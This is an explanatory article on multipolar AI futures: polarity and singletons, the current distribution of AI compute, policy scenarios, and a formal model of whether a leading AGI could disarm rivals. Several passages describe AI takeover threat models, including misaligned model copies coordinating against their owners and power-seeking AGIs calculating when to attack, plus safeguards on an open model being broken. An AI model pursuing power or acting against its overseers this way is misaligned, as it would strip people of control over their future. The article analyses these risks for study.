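# Multipolar AI futures: how states, firms and communities could share control, and whether such a world would be stable

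## What does it mean for AI power to have one pole, two or many?

A pole is an actor strong enough that no other actor can simply impose its will on it. A world with one pole is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with three or more multipolar. In the case of AI, the poles are the actors that hold enough of the most capable systems, and of the wealth and weapons they bring, that everyone else has to bargain with them. These actors may be states or companies or, on some accounts, the AI systems themselves.

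Political scientists developed this vocabulary to describe relations among states. Writers on AI borrowed it, changed some of the meanings and added terms because they were thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly any intellectual task a person can do, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all such tasks. Some believe that the first state or group to reach superintelligence could take over the world. The idea of a race has since reached governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recounts that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The paper describes such a race as dangerous, partly because at most one party could win it and that party might not be the United States. A race with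 a single winner would leave one pole, but if a lead in AI turns out to matter less than that, several would remain.

### Counting great powers

According to *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition*, one of the few things most scholars accept about polarity is that it refers to the number of great powers in the international system. The usual definitions, which *The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019) takes from the political scientist John Mearsheimer, are based on how power is distributed. A unipolar system has one state significantly more powerful than the others, and a bipolar system has two. The United States and the Soviet Union were the two poles during the Cold War, and after the Soviet collapse the United States was the only pole.

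Political scientists disagree about whether a state must roughly match the strongest one to count as a pole. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the United States was still the only pole, since no other country came close to it. One of the replies in *Brooks and Wohlforth and Their Critics*, in Foreign Affairs, rejects rough parity as the test. It defines great powers as states with enough resources, diplomatic reach and political skill to affect what other leading countries decide in peacetime and to make a good showing against them in war. Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan were poles by that definition. This looser test seems better for AI. A country whose best models trail the leader's by some months would count as a pole only as long as it could refuse the leader's demands.

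The number of poles also depends on alliances. *The Foundations of Political Realism* compares two networks of agents with the same distribution of power. One has a single pole and the other has two, because their alliances differ. The number of poles can therefore differ from the number of AI laboratories. Four companies that one government can command amount to one pole, or part of one, and a state that rents all its AI from a stronger ally does not add a pole.

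The number of poles changes how states behave. Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist who did most to make polarity a central idea in his field, thought the significant changes come when the number of great powers falls to two or to one. With three or more, a great power can seek safety by allying with another, but with only two, neither has a third to ally with.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

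The United States had no rival in the 1990s but could not control the behaviour of every other state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for a stronger condition. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nothing else could thwart, or even a moral code that spread everywhere, enforced itself and coordinated behaviour across the world. It can contain people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. Every singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which everybody would gain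 from restraint but nobody can count on the others to show it. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

A textbook's answer to the question *What is an AI singleton?* is narrower than Bostrom's definition of a singleton. It describes an AI that gains decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans. A world government with obedient AI would fit Bostrom's definition but not the textbook's.

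Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world. Such a lead could produce a singleton. How large it must be depends on the rivals. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be insufficient today, and that dominating the world may require much more than the power to destroy it.

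The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is the obvious test case, and people disagree about whether it amounted to a single pole. In Katja Grace's online reading group (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had the bomb. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Nobody can settle that now, but the United States of 1945 probably fell short of the stricter standard proposed in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), which requires an effective countermeasure against every possible move by opponents.

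Even if its early monopoly on the atomic bomb gave the United States a decisive advantage, it did not become a singleton, a single authority over the whole world. It did not use the bomb to rule the world, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. A less restrained holder of such an advantage could shut down every other AI programme by threat or force, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes as a way to make the first mover's dominance permanent. Bostrom suspected that an AI would be less restrained, because the things that dissuade a human organisation from seizing power might not work on a machine. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) accepts this but denies that any AI is certain to gain the necessary lead. A singleton could also form without anyone gaining such a lead, through a treaty or the gradual convergence of everyone's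 values.

In this literature, a scenario is "multipolar" if no singleton forms or, as the Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* entry defines it, if no single AI or agent takes over the world. By that definition, a standoff between the United States and China alone would be multipolar, though a political scientist would call it bipolar. The political scientist's usage is more helpful because scholars have long disputed whether two great powers are more stable than several, and using one word for both cases makes that dispute hard to state. A multipolar scenario can also be temporary. In *Scenarios and branch points*, it comes about when AI progress stalls before anyone has a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps because of a treaty, and a later shift of power among the developers could still end in a singleton.

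Whether a leader could get that far ahead depends partly on how fast AI progresses. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research on AI, so each generation speeds up work on the next and progress becomes rapid. A follower's lag is the time by which it trails the leader. A lag of a few months might matter little at ordinary speed but be decisive during an intelligence explosion.

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending at a given level of investment. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that spends $1 million on its defence, the balance is 3:1. This ratio can change as budgets grow. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In these models, extra spending by both sides helps the attacker when spending is low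 and the defender when it is high.

### Organisations or AI systems?

Much writing on AI counts AI systems themselves as poles, not only groups of people. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, asks whether a single superintelligence or several will shape the future, a question that treats the superintelligences as the powers and leaves out governments and companies. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers that there could be several AGIs and several human groups, each with its own interests, and that the human groups might even compete for an AGI's allegiance.

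The number of poles can depend on whether we count governments or the AI systems they rely on. Suppose three rival states each have their own army and data centres, but all run their economies and defences on copies of the same open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Counting governments gives three poles. Now suppose a flaw in training has left every copy with the same unintended goal, and the copies begin to work together across borders against their owners. If they succeed, there is one pole, made up of the copies rather than any of the governments.

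Bostrom (2016) warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that AIs copied from one template might all contain the same flaw in their controls, and that open development could make such sameness more likely. A shared flaw would not by itself make the copies one pole, because they could all fail in the same way and then fight one another. They would also have to act as a unit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises this possibility when it describes AGI agents combining into "Group Agents", such as fully automated corporations, with beliefs and motives distinct from those of their members. The number of machines is therefore a poor guide to the number of poles, since a million coordinated agents may be one power.

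Bostrom considered a single developer that builds several AIs and balances their capabilities so that each can restrain the others. That developer stays dominant as long as its controls work, but if they fail, the AIs compete to replace it. Whether to count organisations or AI systems as poles therefore depends on whether people control the systems. While they do, an AI adds to its owner's power and is not a separate pole. Once AI systems pursue power for themselves, rivalries between their owners matter much less. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith used "multipolar" for a catastrophe in which many AI systems of similar capability compete and cooperate with one another. His main concern is whether humans have lost their share of power, however many machines hold it.

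### From one authority to a network

The number of poles is only a rough description, because actual arrangements differ by degree. Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds work towards decentralised AI, places them on a spectrum in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. At the unipolar end, one global authority controls a single superintelligent system and keeps the world stable through strict surveillance and enforcement. In between, a few governments might each manage a nationalised AI project, or many corporations, non-profits and public-interest groups might collaborate on shared projects. At the multipolar end, AI agents, people and hybrids of the two form a network and cooperate through distributed protocols, institutions and shared norms.

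Moving along this line changes the kind of actor, from governments to firms to individuals and machines, as well as the number. It also changes the relations among them, since Duettmann describes the network as cooperative. Actors who preyed on one another could be just as decentralised. Duettmann does list the dangers: widespread access to civilisation-threatening weapons, repeated takeover attempts, and "multipolar traps", in which actors pursuing their own interests produce a result that is bad for all.

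If the network's shared norms became universal and self-enforcing, and steered behaviour across the whole world, the network would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, however many actors it contained.

### Peace, durability and safety

A multipolar world could be stable in three senses. It could be peaceful, meaning that the poles do not go to war with one another. It could be durable, meaning that power stays divided among several poles. Or it could be safe, meaning that people survive and keep control of their future.

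A multipolar system can last without being peaceful. The international system had several great powers in 1914 and still had several in 1919, although Austria-Hungary was no longer one of them and a war among the powers had killed millions of people. When Waltz called multipolar systems stable in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), he meant that they last. He argued that almost any event leaves such a system with several poles, the Second World War being the exception, but that the system is prone to war. He thought bipolar systems were more peaceful but less durable.

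In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro points out that research on unipolar systems treats durability and peacefulness as separate issues, and his own answers to them differ. He argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that a world with one great power can last if that power chooses the right strategy, but he expects plenty of conflict in it. The United States was at war for thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War. None of those wars was between poles, because there was only one. If peace means the absence of war between poles, a unipolar world is peaceful by definition, even if it contains a good deal of fighting.

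Safety can fail while the other two hold. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control let it stop every internal challenge. If it turned bad, the whole civilisation would turn bad with it, and no neighbouring state could intervene, take in emigrants or set a better example. A world of many AI powers could end up much the same if the AIs took control from people and then kept a lasting truce among themselves.

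## How is AI power spread today, and what forms could a multipolar world take?

In late 2026 the number of poles depends on what one counts. The United States holds about seven tenths of the world's AI compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI, so compute is close to unipolar when measured by country. But several American companies split that share, and Chinese laboratories with far fewer chips publish models that are months behind the best. From here, a multipolar world could take at least four forms: a few state projects, several firms under one or two governments, a coalition facing a rival, or wide diffusion to small groups. The forms differ in who trains the systems, who runs them and who commands armed force.

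### Turning shares into a number of poles

Counting holders is misleading when one of them has 72% of a resource and another has 10%. The effective number of holders corrects for this. One squares each holder's share, adds the squares, and divides 1 by the total:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The effective number of holders is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares, so four holders with a quarter each give 4. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that in May 2025 about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. If the rest of the world counts as one holder with the remaining 10%, the squared shares add up to 0.595 and the effective number is about 1.7.

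This measures how unevenly holders divide a resource, which is only part of what makes a pole. China has nuclear weapons and the world's second-largest economy, so nobody could impose their will on it just because it has only a tenth of the chips. A large share also counts for less if someone else can cut it off.

### Chips and the machines that make them

The supply chain for AI chips depends on a single company at several points. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The effective number of suppliers at both points is close to 1. Chip design is more competitive. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder, and Huawei has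 a small but growing share. Nvidia's share alone keeps the effective number of designers below 2.8 (1 divided by 0.6 squared).

Google may be gaining on Nvidia. Broadcom, which builds Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The new shipments equalled 2 million of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is now the standard unit for comparing compute.

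China still buys many of its chip-making machines abroad. KrASIA, a business news site, reported from Chinese customs data that the Netherlands and Japan remained the main foreign suppliers by place of shipment. Direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34% to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017, while imports from Singapore reached $5.7 billion and those from Malaysia $3.4 billion. Some of the imports from Singapore and Malaysia are American tools. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

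Controlling a bottleneck gives Taiwan and the Netherlands leverage, but it does not make them poles, because small countries lack the means to hold out against a determined great power.

### Compute by country and by company

In October 2026 Epoch AI published estimates, based on customs records, of where AI chips have gone since 2022. The United States received 72% of the compute and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. The effective number of holders is 1.8 if the other 18% belongs to one holder and 1.9 if many small holders share it.

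The American share of new compute has been growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures, puts it at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026. The effective number for new compute was at least 1.9 from 2022 to 2024 and fell to 1.5 or 1.6 in the first half of 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will reach around 15%, Europe 5%, and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%. That would leave about 69% for the United States and an effective number of about 1.9, so compute would still be more concentrated than if two equal poles shared it.

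China's share of the world's AI compute is hard to estimate because so much of its compute is smuggled in or located in other countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted legal purchases, smuggling, domestic production and foreign rental, and estimated a total of about 2.8 million in April 2026. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, was nearly the same, but ChinaTalk claimed confidence only to within an order of magnitude. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents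 worldwide by the end of 2025, so 2.8 million would be at most 14% of the world total.

China's access to rented chips depends on US policy. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, and about a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule, but if it does, China will have less compute than the raw totals suggest.

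Power is much more widely spread among companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the five big American data-centre operators (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta owned roughly 10%. If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split the other 36 points evenly, and the remaining owners are small, the effective number of owners is about 8. An uneven split would bring it closer to 7.

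The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train frontier models, the most capable of their time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers used in December 2025: OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.62 million. The effective number of developers among these five is 4.5. The ranking at the top is uncertain, since DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, to running open-weight models, and to recommender systems such as the one that fills an Instagram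 feed.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre belonging to xAI, a direct competitor, and part of another. The power of such developers therefore depends on their suppliers continuing to rent to them.

The number of leading developers could also shrink. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI doubts this could continue, because compute at that scale would require AI to speed up the whole economy.

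### Models and users

Rivals are closer together in models than in chips. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. The gap between the two is small on some measures. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a compilation of public reports, cites Stanford's finding that in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. If Arena's scores work like chess ratings, the American model would win about 56% of direct comparisons.

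The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated the American lead at around 6.5 months, according to Heffernan. Its analysts reasoned that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute should be worth a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese laboratories make up roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If that is right, followers stay close partly because leaders sell access to their best models, and a leader that kept those models to itself would probably widen its lead.

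The lag of open-weight models is measured separately from that of Chinese models, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at about four months in May 2026. An average like this can hide larger gaps in particular skills. For example, the American and British governments jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, and found it significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks.

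Small developers can also build more capable models than one would expect from the compute figures. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, thanks to careful selection of its training data.

Chinese firms' share of the AI market looks different when measured by revenue than by usage. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. If each country's firms are treated as one bloc, the effective number of blocs is 1.2. But on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models often ranked highest by volume of text processed in 2026 because they were cheap and open. Customers who download a model and run it themselves pay its maker nothing, so revenue understates how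 widely Chinese models have spread.

| Layer | Shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture of leading AI chips | TSMC almost all | about 1 |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia over 60% | below 2.8 |
| Compute by country, since 2022 | US 72%, China 10%, others 18% | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| New compute by country, first half of 2026 | US 78% | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | Google 25%, four other US firms 46% | about 8 |
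| Compute by developer, end of 2025 (top five only) | 28%, 26%, 19%, 16%, 10% | 4.5 |
| AI revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic against six Chinese firms | 91%, 9% | 1.2 |

The figures for countries and companies include many of the same chips. All five of the top developers are American, so they count as four or five separate poles only if the US government cannot direct them.

### Two sets of scenarios

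*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, is one of the more systematic attempts to map where this could lead. The researchers reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They sorted the scenarios by geopolitical outcome and by how centralised AGI development is, with either a single actor in the lead or several in a tight race.

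| | Empowers the US | Empowers US adversaries | Weakens both | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Not every outcome in the upper row is multipolar. Cold War 2 has two poles, and the coalition of democracies ends with the United States pulling away from its rivals. In The Corked Bottle, as Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises it, a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to stop developing AGI, leaving the distribution of power roughly unchanged. Pavel and colleagues also mention an outcome in which the United States and its adversaries both gain relative to everyone else, but they include it in the first two columns because one side usually gains more. For counting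 poles, that case would be better listed separately.

The RAND team chose scenarios for their impact, not their probability, so inclusion in the table is not evidence that a scenario is likely. The interviews that shaped the selection were mostly with AI experts, so the scenarios probably omit whatever those experts overlooked. The axes also affect each other. Cheaper training increases the number of developers, while export controls on chips reduce it.

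*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios that vary in the speed of progress and the degree of centralisation. Each has two endings, which is useful because the same starting point can lead to quite different distributions of power.

### A few state projects

In this form, governments train the most capable systems in their own laboratories or in companies they direct. They decide who may use the systems, and they command the armed forces that use them. Because a single authority in each state controls training, deployment and force, each project that can withstand the others is a pole.

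RAND's Cold War 2 scenario comes closest to this. The United States and China reach roughly equal AGI, although each tries to deny the other research and resources. Drones, submarines and cyber weapons that operate with little human control make an accidental clash more likely, while disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea continue. Both governments try to lock other countries into their own AGI, so countries without an AGI project have to choose a supplier. RAND classifies the scenario as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear advantage.

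Compute is now divided very unequally, so Cold War 2 depends on followers managing with much less of it. Pavel and colleagues leave open whether being a fast follower would be enough. A third state project looks even harder, because if Europe had 5% of world compute in 2031, its share would be about a fourteenth of the American one. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that researchers have given the whole question less rigorous attention than the technology itself.

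### Several firms under one or two governments

This form is closest to the present. Companies train the models, partly on one another's hardware, and sell them through their own products and the big cloud services. Governments command the armed forces and write the rules for chips, exports and data centres. OpenAI, for example, trains on computers owned mainly by Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and serves around a billion users. The US government doesn't run any of this, but it can decide which countries receive the chips.

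If governments could command the firms in a crisis, the world would have only one or two poles. The Centre for Future Generations' Big AI scenario explores the opposite possibility. A wave of deepfake crises pushes the United States towards restricting open models, investors demand closed systems, and a few companies end up controlling the AI that people use in their daily lives. In an ending called "silicon blackmail", the companies have so much control that even governments cannot challenge them.

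A company without an army could blackmail a government if the government's offices, power grid and defences ran on its systems and no competitor could replace them at short notice. But the company's data centres stand on some government's territory and use its electricity, and that government can send police to them. Blackmail would work best if the government had let its own expertise decline, or if the company had spread its data centres over several countries. At the end of 2025 the effective number of developers was about 4.5, so a government that fell out with one could still have turned to another.

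### A coalition facing a rival

In RAND's "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. The United States and Europe agree on common rules that let the technology spread quickly in both their markets, and they work with other allies to restrict China's and Russia's access to the chips and data they need. China makes breakthroughs but cannot fully exploit them.

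The allies train AI in several member countries and deploy it under shared rules, but each keeps its own armed forces, and the American forces are by far the strongest. While the alliance holds, the world has at most two blocs. If it broke up, some members might become poles, but others would not, because they had only been buying AI from their allies.

The coalition's power comes from controlling the narrow points of the AI supply chain. The United States does not control them all, so it needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to join it in withholding machines, memory and chips. Pavel and colleagues accept that diverging interests among allies would undermine the scenario, and the trade in American tools through Singapore and Malaysia shows how goods get past restrictions even when governments agree on them. For the scenario to hold, AGI must also not favour attackers over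 defenders, it must earn enough to keep private investors interested, and developers must be able to make it do what people intend.

### Wide diffusion to small groups

The last form spreads advanced AI to towns, small firms, associations, criminal gangs and individuals. In Pavel and colleagues' version, The Wild Frontier, both the United States and its adversaries end up weaker because non-state actors gain the power that states lose.

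Open-weight models already spread some control over AI, but they spread deployment much further than training. Training a model still takes a great deal of compute, while anyone with a modest amount can then run and adapt it. A village can keep using a downloaded model without the maker's permission, but it relies on the maker or a rival to publish the next version. Small groups could therefore have a lot of independence while a few laboratories determine how quickly the models improve.

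In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, progress slows, models become small enough to run on phones and laptops, and communities adapt them to their own languages and needs. The scenario has two endings. In "A bright winter", one last giant training run disappoints, investors retreat, and cheap local AI becomes an ordinary tool that people have time to get used to. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds, and four months later a rival company publishes an open-weight model that matches the one it produced, with safeguards meant to prevent malicious changes. A research collective breaks the safeguards in December 2027, and uncensored copies spread among hackers, who overwhelm small companies and local governments. The United States, the EU and China then ban the open publication of large models, and small businesses have to buy protection from closed AI providers, so the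 spread of AI ends up strengthening large companies and the state.

The premise of Plateau, that private funding for giant projects dries up by 2026, now looks wrong. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of that year, and the world's spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. However, the scenario's mayhem ending requires a powerful open-weight model, not a plateau. In the scenario, the open model follows the closed one by four months, the same gap that Epoch AI later estimated.

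Some writers have tried to design a workable world of diffuse AI power. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative to the single self-rewriting machine that many people had pictured. He observed that AI research consists of separate tasks, such as preparing data, designing models and testing them, and that AI could automate each of these without any single system improving itself. The result would be a large collection of services, including some that build new services on request. Each would have a limited task and budget, and some would check the work of others. Together they could do everything an AGI could do, but none would need long-term goals of its own.

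Critics of Drexler's proposal expect customers to want agents that pursue goals with little supervision, since having a person approve every step slows the work. Demand has moved in that direction, with Epoch AI reporting very rapid growth in coding and agentic work in 2026. Drexler did allow for agents that complete a defined task, such as fixing a bug, but an agent that runs a company for years fits his proposal much less well. The proposal also leaves open who owns the services. If Drexler is right, a thousand specialised systems in one company's data centres would be safer than a single AI that is hard to control, but they would still add to the power of one owner.

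*Gaming the Future* (2022), which Duettmann wrote with Christine Peterson and the computer scientist Mark Miller for the Foresight Institute, addresses ownership more directly than her spectrum from one authority to a network. They see civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, made up of people and machines that achieve more by cooperating than any could alone, and they want AI systems to join it. Cooperation would be voluntary. Cryptography would let strangers make contracts that execute automatically, and secure software would give each program only the permissions its task requires, limiting the damage a hostile participant could do. They favour many parties watching one another over a single global monitor as protection against physical dangers such as home-made weapons.

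Cryptographic contracts can transfer money and data without a court, but they cannot stop a missile or a pathogen, so a decentralised network would rely on its participants monitoring one another to deal with the worst cases. Nobody has tried such monitoring among many mistrustful groups with advanced AI. The participants would also need their own hardware. If ownership of compute stayed as it was at the end of 2025, most of the network would run in the data centres of five American companies, on chips from one Taiwanese manufacturer.

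## Could the first holder of superhuman AI disarm the rest before they catch up?

The first holder of superhuman AI could disarm its rivals if it prepared and carried out an attack before they caught up and finished their defences. Today's followers trail the leaders by months, so an attack that took only days might succeed. Disarming a state with nuclear weapons would probably take much longer, and a failed attempt could bring retaliation. A lead of a few months looks too short for that, unless an intelligence explosion makes the leader far more capable in that time.

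### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of this race. Their competitors are AGIs that pursue power for themselves, though much of the reasoning also applies to a state or company that controls its AI. An attack, in their sense, permanently disables any rival that has not completed a defence. The model has four durations:

- Takeoff time (T) runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is acting autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
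- Lag (L) is the time between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (A) is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (D) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

The leader can strike T + A after its takeoff begins. The follower begins L later, so it completes its defence at L + T + D. The leader wins if

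T + A < L + T + D

T appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

A < L + D

Whether the leader can disarm a follower depends on the lag between them and on how long attack and defence take, not on whether takeoff lasts ten days or ten years. Suppose the follower gets superhuman AI 30 days after the leader, an attack takes 20 days and a defence takes 5. The leader strikes on day 20, 15 days before the follower's defence is ready. The follower survives only if the attack takes longer than the lag and the defence combined, so a follower that can defend as fast as the leader can attack still loses.

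The cancellation requires both AGIs' takeoffs to last equally long. A follower that copied the leader's methods might be quicker, and if its takeoff were four months shorter, it would close a four-month lag.

The speed of AI still matters because it affects how long attack (A) and defence (D) take. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the follower lags by 51, so the leader wins by one day. If a shortage of resources made both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack would need 150 days, but the follower would be ready after 126. Conversely, AI that speeds up attack and defence without shortening the lag helps the leader.

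The simplest version of the model assumes that there are only two AGIs and that each knows which is ahead. The leader can attack or pursue its other goals, while the follower can defend or pursue its other goals. If an AGI chooses to attack or defend, it does so as soon as it can. An attack succeeds if and only if the target has not finished its defence. There is one round, neither AGI knows what the other has chosen, and they cannot bargain instead of fighting.

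### Putting numbers into the model

Nobody knows the real values of A, D and L, but a rough idea of which is longest is enough to set a minimum on the leader's chance of winning. The three durations can be ordered in six ways. The leader always wins if the lag is longer than the attack, because the follower is still in takeoff when the attack comes. It also always wins if defence takes longer than attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give probabilities for someone who expects the lag to last months, attack and defence to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack.

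| Longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Only if lag plus defence exceeds attack |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Only if lag plus defence exceeds attack |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. That is a lower bound, because the leader would also win in some of the remaining cases. For example, if the attack took 10 days, the lag was 8 days and the defence took 5 days, the leader would win because 8 + 5 is more than 10. The 0.92 follows from the guess that attacks take days and lags last months, so it isn't evidence for that guess.

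A more precise method models each duration as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. The table below shows standard deviations in brackets. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculated the first and last rows, and the middle row applies their method to an intermediate case.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the leader wins |
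|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | nearly 1 |
| 15 (3) | 20 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.32 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.003 |

In the middle case, L + D − A has a mean of 15 + 3 − 20 = −2 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. The leader wins if the result is above zero, which has a probability of about 0.32. If the unit is a day, shortening the attack by five days would raise the leader's chance to about 0.75, and lengthening it by ten would reduce that chance to almost zero.

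The near-certainty in the last row comes from the small standard deviations. If they were three times as large, the leader's chance would rise from 0.003 to about 0.18. The real uncertainty about how long disabling a rival would take is surely more than a few days, so the model's extreme results deserve little trust.

### What changes when the assumptions are relaxed

A leader that could win might still choose not to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore let each AGI weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. If V is the value of victory, F the value of a failed attack, N the value of not attacking, and p the leader's estimate of its chance of winning, it attacks when

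p > (N − F) / (V − F)

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, not attacking is worth 20, and a failed attack is worth 10. The leader attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is above 11%. If failure meant a devastating counterattack worth −100, its chance would have to be above 60%. A leader with a 32% chance, as in the middle row of the table, would attack in the first case and hold back in the second.

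Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think victory would usually be worth far more to the leader than peace, because a surviving rival could obstruct its goals or overtake it and attack. They expect leaders to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. A follower should defend even if it has only a small chance of finishing in time, because being disabled is its worst outcome.

They think that letting either AGI attack or defend makes little difference. The follower's attack would beat the leader's defence only if L + A < D, and even then the leader might strike first. They also think the leader would rarely choose to defend, because a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence. That claim about failed attacks is doubtful if the target has nuclear weapons.

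Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. An AGI might be sure that the gap is six months but give itself only a 50% chance of being the leader. It would then be less confident that an attack would work and more worried about being attacked, so it would have more reason to defend itself.

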